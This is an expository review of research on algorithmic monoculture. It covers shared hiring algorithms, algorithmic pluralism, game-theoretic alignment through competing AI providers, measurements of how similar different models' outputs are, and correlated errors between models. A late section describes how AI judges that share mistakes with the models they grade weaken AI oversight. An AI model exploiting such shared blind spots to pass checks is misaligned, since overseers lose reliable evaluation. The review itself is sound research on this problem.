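These results assume that firms look for the same qualities and that applicants' preferences over firms are random. In simulations with more similar preferences, the same groups gained and lost on average, though few applicants can get their favourite job when everyone wants the same one. Peng and Garg expect that monoculture might do more harm if firms had different needs, because a shared score would give less weight to strengths that only one firm values. They do not model an algorithm that is biased against a whole group.

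### Five employers and one qualified applicant

A simple calculation shows why people worry about being shut out by every employer. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032.$$

If five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2 and their errors are independent, all five would reject an average of 32 out of 100,000 qualified applicants. If they use the same algorithm and make identical errors, all five would reject 20,000. Qualified applicants get an average of one wrong rejection each in both cases. Sharing the algorithm concentrates the rejections on fewer people, and it also raises the chance that all five accept a qualified applicant from 0.33 to 0.8.

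The calculation does not directly apply to a market with a fixed number of jobs. In Peng and Garg's model, as in Hedden and Raghavan's example, sharing an algorithm does not change how many people go without work. Employers who wrongly reject qualified people fill the jobs with others. The calculation fits better where there is no quota, such as when lenders approve everyone they consider likely to repay.

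*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that such comparisons also depend on the choice of null model. Suppose half the qualified applicants have unusual CVs, and each employer wrongly rejects these applicants with probability 0.35 and the others with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.2, but the chance that all five employers reject a qualified applicant is now about 0.0026, eight times the earlier figure, even though the employers still decide separately and share no algorithm.

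### Pluralism of opportunity

If the harm is being shut out everywhere, giving employers different algorithms may not prevent it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a decision point, such as an entrance exam, that people must pass to reach other opportunities. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access, while its legitimacy depends on whether its use is justified.

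Fishkin discusses an imaginary society, originally from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which warriors have all the wealth and respect and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Even if every child received the same training, anyone without a talent for fighting would have no way to a good life. Jain and colleagues argue that a bottleneck this severe calls for action even when the test is accurate and fair. They apply the same reasoning to a CV-screening service that many large employers use.

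"Algorithmic Pluralism: A Structural Approach to Equal Opportunity" distinguishes five things that could vary in algorithmic decisions: the algorithms' components, the criteria, the decision process, the decision-makers and the opportunities people end up with. Algorithmic pluralism, as the paper defines it, requires only variety in opportunities, and the other four are useful only as ways to achieve it. Ten employers using ten different vendors would not achieve pluralism if they all rejected the same people. A single algorithm could achieve it, for instance by including some randomness so that it did not always exclude the same people.

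Algorithmic pluralism differs from pluralistic alignment because it concerns access to jobs, loans and housing, and a system could spread these widely while ignoring what people value. But it offers a useful test of diversity between models, namely whether their differences change what happens to anyone. It also leaves a difficult trade-off, because random selection widens access by sometimes passing over the highest-scoring candidate. This is harder to defend when choosing a surgeon than when choosing among 500 similar applicants for an office job.

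### When competing providers can serve one user

In the hiring models, everyone agrees on which outcomes are better, and the difficulty is finding them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study what happens when AI providers' goals conflict with the user's. Their main example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model has useful medical information, but its sponsor also wants to sell drugs.

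The players are one user, Alice, and $k$ providers. Alice chooses an action $a$, such as a treatment, and the best choice depends on a fact $y$ that she does not know, such as the patient's disease. Her utility $u_A(a,y)$ measures how good the result is for her, and $U_i(a,y)$ measures how good it is for provider $i$. The providers have information about $y$ that Alice lacks, and she may have information that they lack.

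Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply at every point in any conversation. Releasing a model with fixed parameters is one such commitment. In the simplest version of the game, Alice then works out how useful each model would be to her, talks to the most useful one, and acts. Providers care about what Alice does even if she picks a competitor's model.

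The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities is close to Alice's. There must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, a constant $c$ and a small error $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the providers' utilities, so the condition is that Alice's utility lies in or near it, up to a constant. No single provider has to share her goals, and nobody needs to know the weights.

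For example, suppose the doctor can prescribe drug A, a generic drug B or drug C. One company makes A and another makes C.

| | Drug A | Generic B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Maker of A | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Maker of C | 0 | 6 | 8 |

Neither company shares the doctor's first choice. But the average of (8, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 8) is the doctor's (4, 6, 4), so the condition holds with equal weights and no error. If the doctor were going to prescribe A, the maker of C would get 0, so it would do better to give honest advice that leads to B and get 6. The maker of A has the same reason to steer the doctor away from C.

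The example illustrates the condition but does not prove the theorem. This doctor already knows what each option is worth, so needs no advice. The theorem has to cover unknown facts, long conversations and every possible equilibrium among the providers.

Let $U^*$ be the utility Alice would get from a single provider that shared her goals perfectly. The theorem states that in every Nash equilibrium, she gets at least

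$$U^* - 2\varepsilon.$$

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose Alice gets less than this in some equilibrium.
2. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. Alice would then choose that provider and get $U^*$.
3. Since this is an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. Each one does at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if Alice had the aligned model.
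4. The same must then be true of the weighted average of their utilities. But that average matches Alice's utility to within $\varepsilon$ (apart from the constant, which cancels), so she can be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off than with the aligned model. This contradicts step 1.

Collina and colleagues also study a version in which Alice talks to all the models before acting. The same guarantee holds if a perfectly aligned model could teach her which action is best. This extra requirement is necessary because her response must depend only on what she learns, not on which provider told her.

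One test of the convex-hull condition used 100 rewordings of a single prompt to create models with slightly different values. The best weighted average of these models had about 52% less error than the best single model in matching a target set of ethical judgements, and 71% less in matching people's average film ratings. A simple unweighted average matched the film ratings less well than the best single model did. The weighted results support the idea that a combination can match a person better than any single model in it, but reworded prompts are a poor stand-in for companies with conflicting commercial interests. In a separate test with survey data, weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model.

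### Many users and personalised models

The theorem covers only one user. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend it to many users with different values and compare two kinds of market. In a personalised market, a provider can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot that remembers its users might. In an anonymous market, each provider has one rule for everyone, as with an open-weight model.

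The result for personalised models requires a condition called Weak Market Alignment. A provider's utility must be roughly a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be close to a non-negatively weighted combination of the providers' terms for that user. If these conditions hold, every user gets nearly as much utility in every equilibrium as from a hypothetical, perfectly aligned provider that has only the information shared by all the providers satisfying the condition. The guarantee is therefore weaker when those providers have little knowledge in common.

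Personalisation helps because a provider can improve its advice to one user without changing what it tells anyone else. A version of the paper's counterexample shows what goes wrong without it. Ana and Ben each want to open a shop in whichever of 20 towns is about to grow. Each gets 1 for choosing the right town, 0 for choosing a wrong one and 0.1 for not opening a shop. Without advice, neither opens a shop, because a random guess has an expected payoff of only 0.05.

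Two AI providers, one backing Ana and the other backing Ben, know which town is right. Ana's provider gets one point if Ana chooses that town and two points if Ben doesn't. Ben's provider has the same payoffs with the names swapped. If the models are anonymous, any advice reaches both Ana and Ben. A provider then gets two points for staying silent but only one for revealing the town, so both stay silent, and Ana and Ben are left with 0.1 each.

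If the models are personalised, Ana's backer can tell only Ana, and Ben's backer can tell only Ben. Both users then get 1. The providers also get 1 each, which is less than they had when both were silent, but neither can gain by being the only one to go silent again.

Anonymous models need a stronger condition, Strong Market Alignment. Each relevant provider's utility must be close to a combination of the users' utilities, again with non-negative weights, and every user must have a positive weight for at least one provider. A provider may care about some users more than others, but it cannot benefit from harming any of them. Ana's backer fails this condition because it benefits when Ben remains uninformed.

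Strong Market Alignment is not sufficient by itself. Collina and colleagues prove the guarantee when a single conversation rule is best for every user, which is the case if a provider can reveal everything it knows. Otherwise, a model can first ask which type of user it is talking to and respond accordingly. Users have no reason to lie, since the truthful answer gets them the responses that suit them best. This restores most of the benefit of personalisation, provided that users lose little by using one round of conversation for the question.

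New users can also make existing users worse off in an anonymous market. In one example, a provider willingly informs its only user, whose utility is 1. When a second user joins whom the provider prefers to keep uninformed, the provider stops revealing anything, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. In a personalised market, the original users keep their guarantee whoever else joins.

The researchers checked both conditions on US survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Errors were about 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. These errors measure how well the models' answers fit the formulas. They do not show whether competition would produce the predicted result, because the models were not competing to serve the groups.

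### Assumptions that could fail in practice

All these guarantees assume that providers reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, and real companies may keep changing their models without reaching one. Providers could also collude. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but several may gain by changing together. Ana's and Ben's backers, for example, would each get two points instead of one if they agreed to say nothing. Such an agreement would be easier to maintain among a few companies than among many.

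Users also have to recognise better advice and switch to it. A doctor may not find out for years which model recommended the better drug, and a hospital may have signed a long contract with one provider. Suppose Alice loses utility $s$ by moving to another provider. She will switch only if a competitor's advice is better by more than $s$, so the same proof guarantees her only $U^*$ minus the larger of $s$ and $2\varepsilon$. Personalisation could increase $s$, because a chatbot that has learned a user's preferences over several years is harder to replace.

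Shared biases can break the convex-hull condition. In the drug example, suppose both companies lose money when the doctor prescribes the generic, B, so that its value to each falls from 6 to 3. Their utilities are now (8, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 8), which average to (4, 3, 4). B is still best for the doctor but now has the lowest average value to the companies. No choice of weights and constant brings the error below 1.5, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only $6 - 2 \times 1.5 = 3$. This guarantee is empty, because even the worst drug is worth 4 to the doctor. The companies still disagree strongly about A and C, but that disagreement does not help the doctor reach B.

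The same problem affects a more optimistic argument for the condition. Collina and colleagues show that if developers all aim at the user's values and err in independent, random directions, the average of enough models will be close to those values. With three possible actions, ten possible states of the world and utilities between 0 and 1, their formula requires 355 models to be 95% sure of an error no greater than 0.1, though fewer may be enough in practice. If the models instead share a bias from common training data or a common teacher model, adding more of them brings the average closer to the biased values rather than the user's.

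## Comparisons of many models' answers to the same open questions

Competition among AI providers can protect users only if their models differ. One way to check is to ask many models the same open questions, which have many acceptable answers, and measure how similar their answers are.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to requests that people had typed into a chatbot. From a public collection of conversations, the researchers extracted 26,070 requests that allow many good answers, and they gave a representative 100 of these to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that let its wording vary. The main analysis covers 25 of the models.

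### Measuring similarity with embeddings

Those 25 models alone produced 125,000 answers, too many to compare by hand, so the researchers used sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows $u$ and $v$ line up:

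$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. With only two numbers per text, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of $(12 + 12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0.

For each model and request, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the model's 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. One of the most similar pairs, at 0.81, was DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Jiang and colleagues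 use the term "artificial hivemind" for both the repetition within each model and the similarity between models.

Some of the similarity comes from the requests. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) labels the 100 requests by how open they are and rates some low, including one for a short summary about the Nissan R390, a car. Accurate summaries of the same car will share many facts, whoever writes them.

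### A stricter baseline

To show that 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any sensible writers' answers to the same request would be more similar than this baseline, because sharing a request already makes answers alike.

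The reanalysis therefore used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. It identified these pairs in two ways, by having a language model sort the answers by main idea and by running a clustering algorithm on the embeddings. The table compares these pairs with the figures that Jiang and colleagues reported for pairs of answers sampled from the same model with a method meant to increase variety.

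| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to a clustering algorithm | 61% | 32% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But pairs of answers from one model score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the stricter baseline does not account for all of the similarity. The baseline may even be too strict, because it comes entirely from models' answers and any style that models share would raise it.

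An average also hides how ideas are distributed. Suppose that two answers score 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they do not. If 80% of a model's answers use one idea and the rest all use different ones, about 64% of pairs share an idea, and the average is

$$0.64 \times 0.85 + 0.36 \times 0.70 \approx 0.80.$$

A model that used the same idea every time, but varied its wording more, could have the same average.

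The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional map and described "just two" clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 2,150 answers to the same request from 43 of the original models and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in only 3.3%. Among 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 80.5% of answers mentioned a river. The answers contain one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

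*Artificial Hivemind* also counts how many models contributed to the 50 most similar answers to each request, and the average was about eight. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinct way of answering, and from about 22 models if the answers were drawn at random. Nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers with a healthy variety of ideas.

The two groups also disagreed about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, because the sampling method had left most of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one method's failure is little evidence that others would fail, and tried rewording the request. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers could classify. The effective number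 of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the published evidence does not establish that an artificial hivemind exists, but they did not rule one out.

### Are people's answers more varied?

A river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that keep choosing it might be writing as people do. Jiang and colleagues did not collect people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

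*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from people and 23 open-weight models to 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. The prompts and human answers came from an existing collection of volunteers' replies to chatbot prompts, and most prompts had about three human answers. The average similarity between two answers to the same prompt was 0.657 for two different people, 0.750 for two different models, and 0.857 for the same model asked twice. Switching to another model therefore gave more variety than asking the same one again, but less than asking another person.

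Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in all 13 languages except Basque. However, low similarity is not always a good sign, because the smallest models sometimes wrote incoherent text outside English, which made their answers look diverse.

Length is a more serious complication, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared 20,000 Reddit comments with one another twice, first using only the first 10 words of each and then the first 150. With the longer versions, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under one embedding model and from 0.452 to 0.612 under another. A third embedding model showed little change. This effect can create a false finding. An earlier analysis had suggested that conservative Reddit users' comments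 became more uniform after late 2022 relative to liberal users' comments. Replacing every comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81% of that difference.

Davey and colleagues checked for this problem by cutting all answers to 500 characters, and the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers barely changed. They did not report the same check for answers from different models, so the finding that one model's repeated answers are alike is better supported than the finding that different models' answers are more alike than different people's.

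Creativity tests point the same way. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 that models' responses to standard tests resembled one another more than people's responses did. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, then asked how much of the human range models can reach. They embedded a set $H$ of human answers and counted an answer $h$ as covered if at least one answer from the model's set $M$ lay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

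$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{h \in H : \text{some } m \in M \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of } h\}|}{|H|}.$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to the median distance from a human answer to its 15th-nearest neighbour among the human answers. For example, suppose people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, lasso cows, make a swing and replace a belt. A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing probably covers three of the four, because lassoing cows is so close to lassoing cattle. To estimate what coverage to expect from people, they use a separate set of human answers as large as the model's set.

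The table gives average coverage for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at a temperature of 1.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List uses for a rope | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Name ten unrelated words | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Write a short Harry Potter story | 0.53 | 0.89 |

More than 90% of the models' answers were close to something a person had written. Most came from the middle of the human range, and the models missed more of the unusual answers at its edges. Yang and colleagues gained less and less coverage from each model they added, and the combined set still covered less than the human comparison set, even though it contained more answers.

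The Harry Potter comparison is less fair than the other two because its human texts came from a fan-fiction site and were not written in response to the models' prompt. The tests also included only small and medium-sized models, so they do not show how much a mixture of the strongest current models would cover.

### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for one-word answers, using prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The October 2026 version puts 96 such prompts to 105 models from more than 20 labs, and asks each model each question eight times. Answers can be checked for a match without embeddings, so neither length nor style affects the result.

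The census scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unusual the answer is among those of all the other models. For an answer $a$,

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a) + 1}{N + V},$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of times other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave in that category, and $V$ is the number of different answers, including the model's own. Adding 1 to the count keeps an answer that no other model gave from having an infinite score. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that an answer is half as common.

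Suppose other models have named a cheese 120 times, with 63 answers of cheddar, seven of gouda and none of halloumi, and that there are eight different answers in all. The scores are then:

- cheddar: $-\log_2(64/128) = 1$ bit
- gouda: $-\log_2(8/128) = 4$ bits
- halloumi: $-\log_2(1/128) = 7$ bits

A model that answers cheddar six times, gouda once and halloumi once averages $(6 \times 1 + 4 + 7)/8 \approx 2.1$ bits. Parikh averages these scores across categories to get one score per model.

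In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and Toyota 94% of the car brands. Even when the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The pattern persisted when Parikh removed the instruction to answer in one word, with oak still the first tree in 95% of replies.

Word frequency alone does not explain the models' choices either. The leading answer in each category took 63% on average, but it would have taken only 12% if the models had chosen among the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text.

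For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with those of American undergraduates, who listed examples of each category in a 2004 study. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The table shows some of the answers, including those for the two exceptions, occupation and country.

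| Category | Answer | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit | Orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

The students mostly named their own country, whereas the models named places such as Japan, France and Canada. A more international group of people would have given more varied answers to that question and probably to others, so the study may understate human variety. But the tasks also differed, because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

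Because each model answered eight times, these percentages mix repetition within a model with agreement between models. Parikh isolated agreement between models by counting only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with complete human data. The most common answer then accounted for 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of the students'. This is clearer evidence of similarity between models than the embedding studies provide, although the questions were much simpler.

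### Differences between models and over time

The models' scores ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, and the next highest score was 3.68. Models from leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits, about the same as the 1.59 average for models from Chinese labs. Models that developers or hobbyists had tuned for a particular persona averaged 2.50.

A high score can mean that a model usually has a different first choice from other models, or that its answers are more random. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 under normal settings but only 0.94 when Parikh asked for its most likely answer each time, so its answers would be very conventional with the randomness turned down.

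Reasoning, or working through a problem before answering, also made answers more conventional. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. They averaged 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 with it.

Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the next one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and mango made up 77% of the fruit answers other than apple. When Parikh asked 44 models for an "unusual fruit", the answers were more varied, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of them. A person who consults several assistants, or asks one to be original, may still get the same few suggestions.

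Related models also share some of their rarer choices. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the census, 56 had a relative as their closest match, compared with about 43 expected from how often and how far each model departs from the common answer. This fits the idea that lineage is a better guide to how independent models are of each other than the number of different model names.

Newer models were more conventional in some families. OpenAI's scores fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and scores also fell for Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen. Claude's scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but some later releases scored higher, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. DeepSeek's scores went up and down.

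Across these six families, later releases were somewhat more conventional on average, but the trend became too weak to distinguish from chance once Parikh compared models only within the same size class. The results therefore do not establish a general trend towards uniformity. They also leave open what causes the declines, though Parikh's tests of open models at successive training stages suggest that supervised fine-tuning moves models furthest towards the common answers.

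*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found a similar narrowing in longer texts. Newer models trained to follow instructions used less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, than older models without that training. The paper measured the variety of language within models' texts, so it does not show whether different models have become more alike.

### Similar content in different styles

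Models' texts can differ recognisably in style and still contain much the same ideas. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared reviews by six models and found that each model's texts formed a distinct cluster by writing style. A reader who could tell the six apart by style might easily assume that their ideas differed just as much.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics exercises and essay feedback written by models with those written by people. The models' texts were 78% more similar to one another in wording and 51% more similar in meaning than the human texts were. The models' exercises and comments also gave students a narrower range of tasks.

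Prompting models for diversity, or training them further to increase it, mostly changed surface details of the texts. For instance, a model might replace apples with bus tickets in a word problem, but students would still practise the same calculation. A similarity score based on wording would count that change as an increase in diversity.

Stories have even more parts that can vary independently, so two stories can share a plot but differ in tone. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines how similar different models' stories are when the models get the same prompt, and audits the controls for the prompt and the methods for measuring narrative.

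In Yang and colleagues' study of Harry Potter stories, people and language models compared human passages with model passages whose embeddings were close enough to count as covering them. They judged the themes clearly similar in 52% of the pairs, the styles in 43% and the events in only 32%. Texts with similar embeddings can therefore share a theme but tell different stories. A low coverage score is similarly ambiguous, since a model can fail to cover a human passage because of its characters, its style or its plot.

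Models also differ more when nobody gives them a topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal prompts with no topic and found that each model family had its own preferences. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, for example, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and about mathematics 24.6% of the time. Models that answer a shared question similarly may therefore still behave differently in other settings.

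### What these answers reveal about values

Agreement about trees reveals almost nothing about models' values, because nobody loses anything when a model chooses oak over elm. The census question about virtues is more relevant to values. It was one of the most divided categories, and the leading answer, honesty, received only 23%. But naming honesty does not show that a model would tell a user an unwelcome truth, and two models that name different virtues might behave identically when those virtues conflict.

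Creative writing can affect values indirectly, through the people and relationships it portrays. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, romances between men and women were 6 percentage points more common in the human passages that the model covered than in those it missed. Romances between men were 3 points less common, though that difference could be due to chance. These results give some support to Lu and Van Kleek's concern that similar models expose people to fewer unfamiliar ideas, because people will read about some kinds of lives less often if models' stories leave them out.

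Jiang and colleagues tested more directly how AI systems handle differences in what people prefer. They collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers, with 25 people judging each answer or pair. They compared these with scores from reward models, which developers use to train other models, and from language models acting as judges. The automatic scores tracked people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. Training on such scores could teach a model to favour one answer where people would accept several, but the study did not test this. Also, many of the requests were matters of taste, such as how to advertise a phone case.

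Testing whether models share values requires questions where every answer gives up something people care about, such as whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. Two models could give opposite advice on that question even if both compare time to a river, or the same advice even if their styles are very different.

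## Tests of whether models make the same mistakes

When a question has a right answer, researchers can compare models' mistakes as well as their wording and ideas. Using one model to check another fails when both are wrong in the same way. Shared mistakes also weaken the argument that having many models reduces risk.

### Agreement between two wrong models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by test score. A Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM leaderboard had 71 models' answers to 14,042.

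Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so models guessing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random guessing would produce 13% agreement, but the models averaged 42%.

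The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair adds to this agreement when the others stay the same. The table gives these increases in percentage points. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

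Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, two highly accurate models from different companies shared more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company. A customer who adds a top model from a second supplier may therefore gain less variety than expected.

Some pairs were far more alike than these characteristics would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. The match could mean that the models share an undisclosed lineage, but it does not prove it.

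In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairings by hand. The differences from the human ratings for two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating counts as an error for every model.

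### AI judges and the models they resemble

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. It understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejects right answers to questions it would have gotten wrong.

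Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied such judges with a similarity measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, meaning the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Two models that give an option 51% and 49% therefore count as similar, even if their top choices differ. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the null model. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each question has $n$ options, then

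$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{n-1}.$$

For two models with 80% accuracy on questions with four options, this gives $0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 0.653$. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is $(0.800 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) \approx 0.42$. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models would.

Nine judges graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the answer key. The researchers measured similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

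The correlation between similarity and the judges' scores averaged 0.84. Much of it arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. They call this preference for similar models "affinity bias", after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer people like themselves. A judge can show this bias without recognising that a model is related to it, since making the same mistakes is enough.

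Using a different kind of AI judge may not prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and AI systems called decision models grade work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and some overlap remained with the vendors' higher-tier models. The cause is unclear. The judges may all have read the criteria too literally, for instance, or the human raters may have disagreed among themselves.

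Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues had small models label the data used to train larger ones, in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two had made different mistakes before this training, presumably because the smaller model's labels then gave it more new information.

Newer models may offer less of this benefit. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that even a different architecture, such as Mamba, might not make models differ much more. If so, varied architectures would protect less against shared errors than the R Street Institute hopes.

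### Easy and hard questions

A null model based only on accuracy can make independent models look connected. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If every question is equally hard and their results are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so their correctness matches on 68%.

Now suppose that both models are certain to answer half of the questions correctly and have a 60% chance on each of the others. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, and their results on any given question are still independent. But they now agree more often:

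| Questions | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| Half certain, half with a 60% chance | 68% | 8% | 76% |

The extra eight percentage points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions. CAPA has the same weakness. If each question had four options and wrong answers were spread evenly among the three incorrect ones, CAPA would give the two models in the second row a score of about 0.15 instead of 0.

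Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters using item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier questions, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$, which comes from the bell curve, turns any number into a probability. For a model with ability 1 and a question with $a_i = 1$, the chance is 98% if $d_i$ is 1 and 50% if it is −1.

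The researchers scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, subtracted this predicted chance, and measured whether the differences were correlated between models. The correlation rises much more when two models both miss a question that each had a 98% chance of getting right than when both miss a very hard one.

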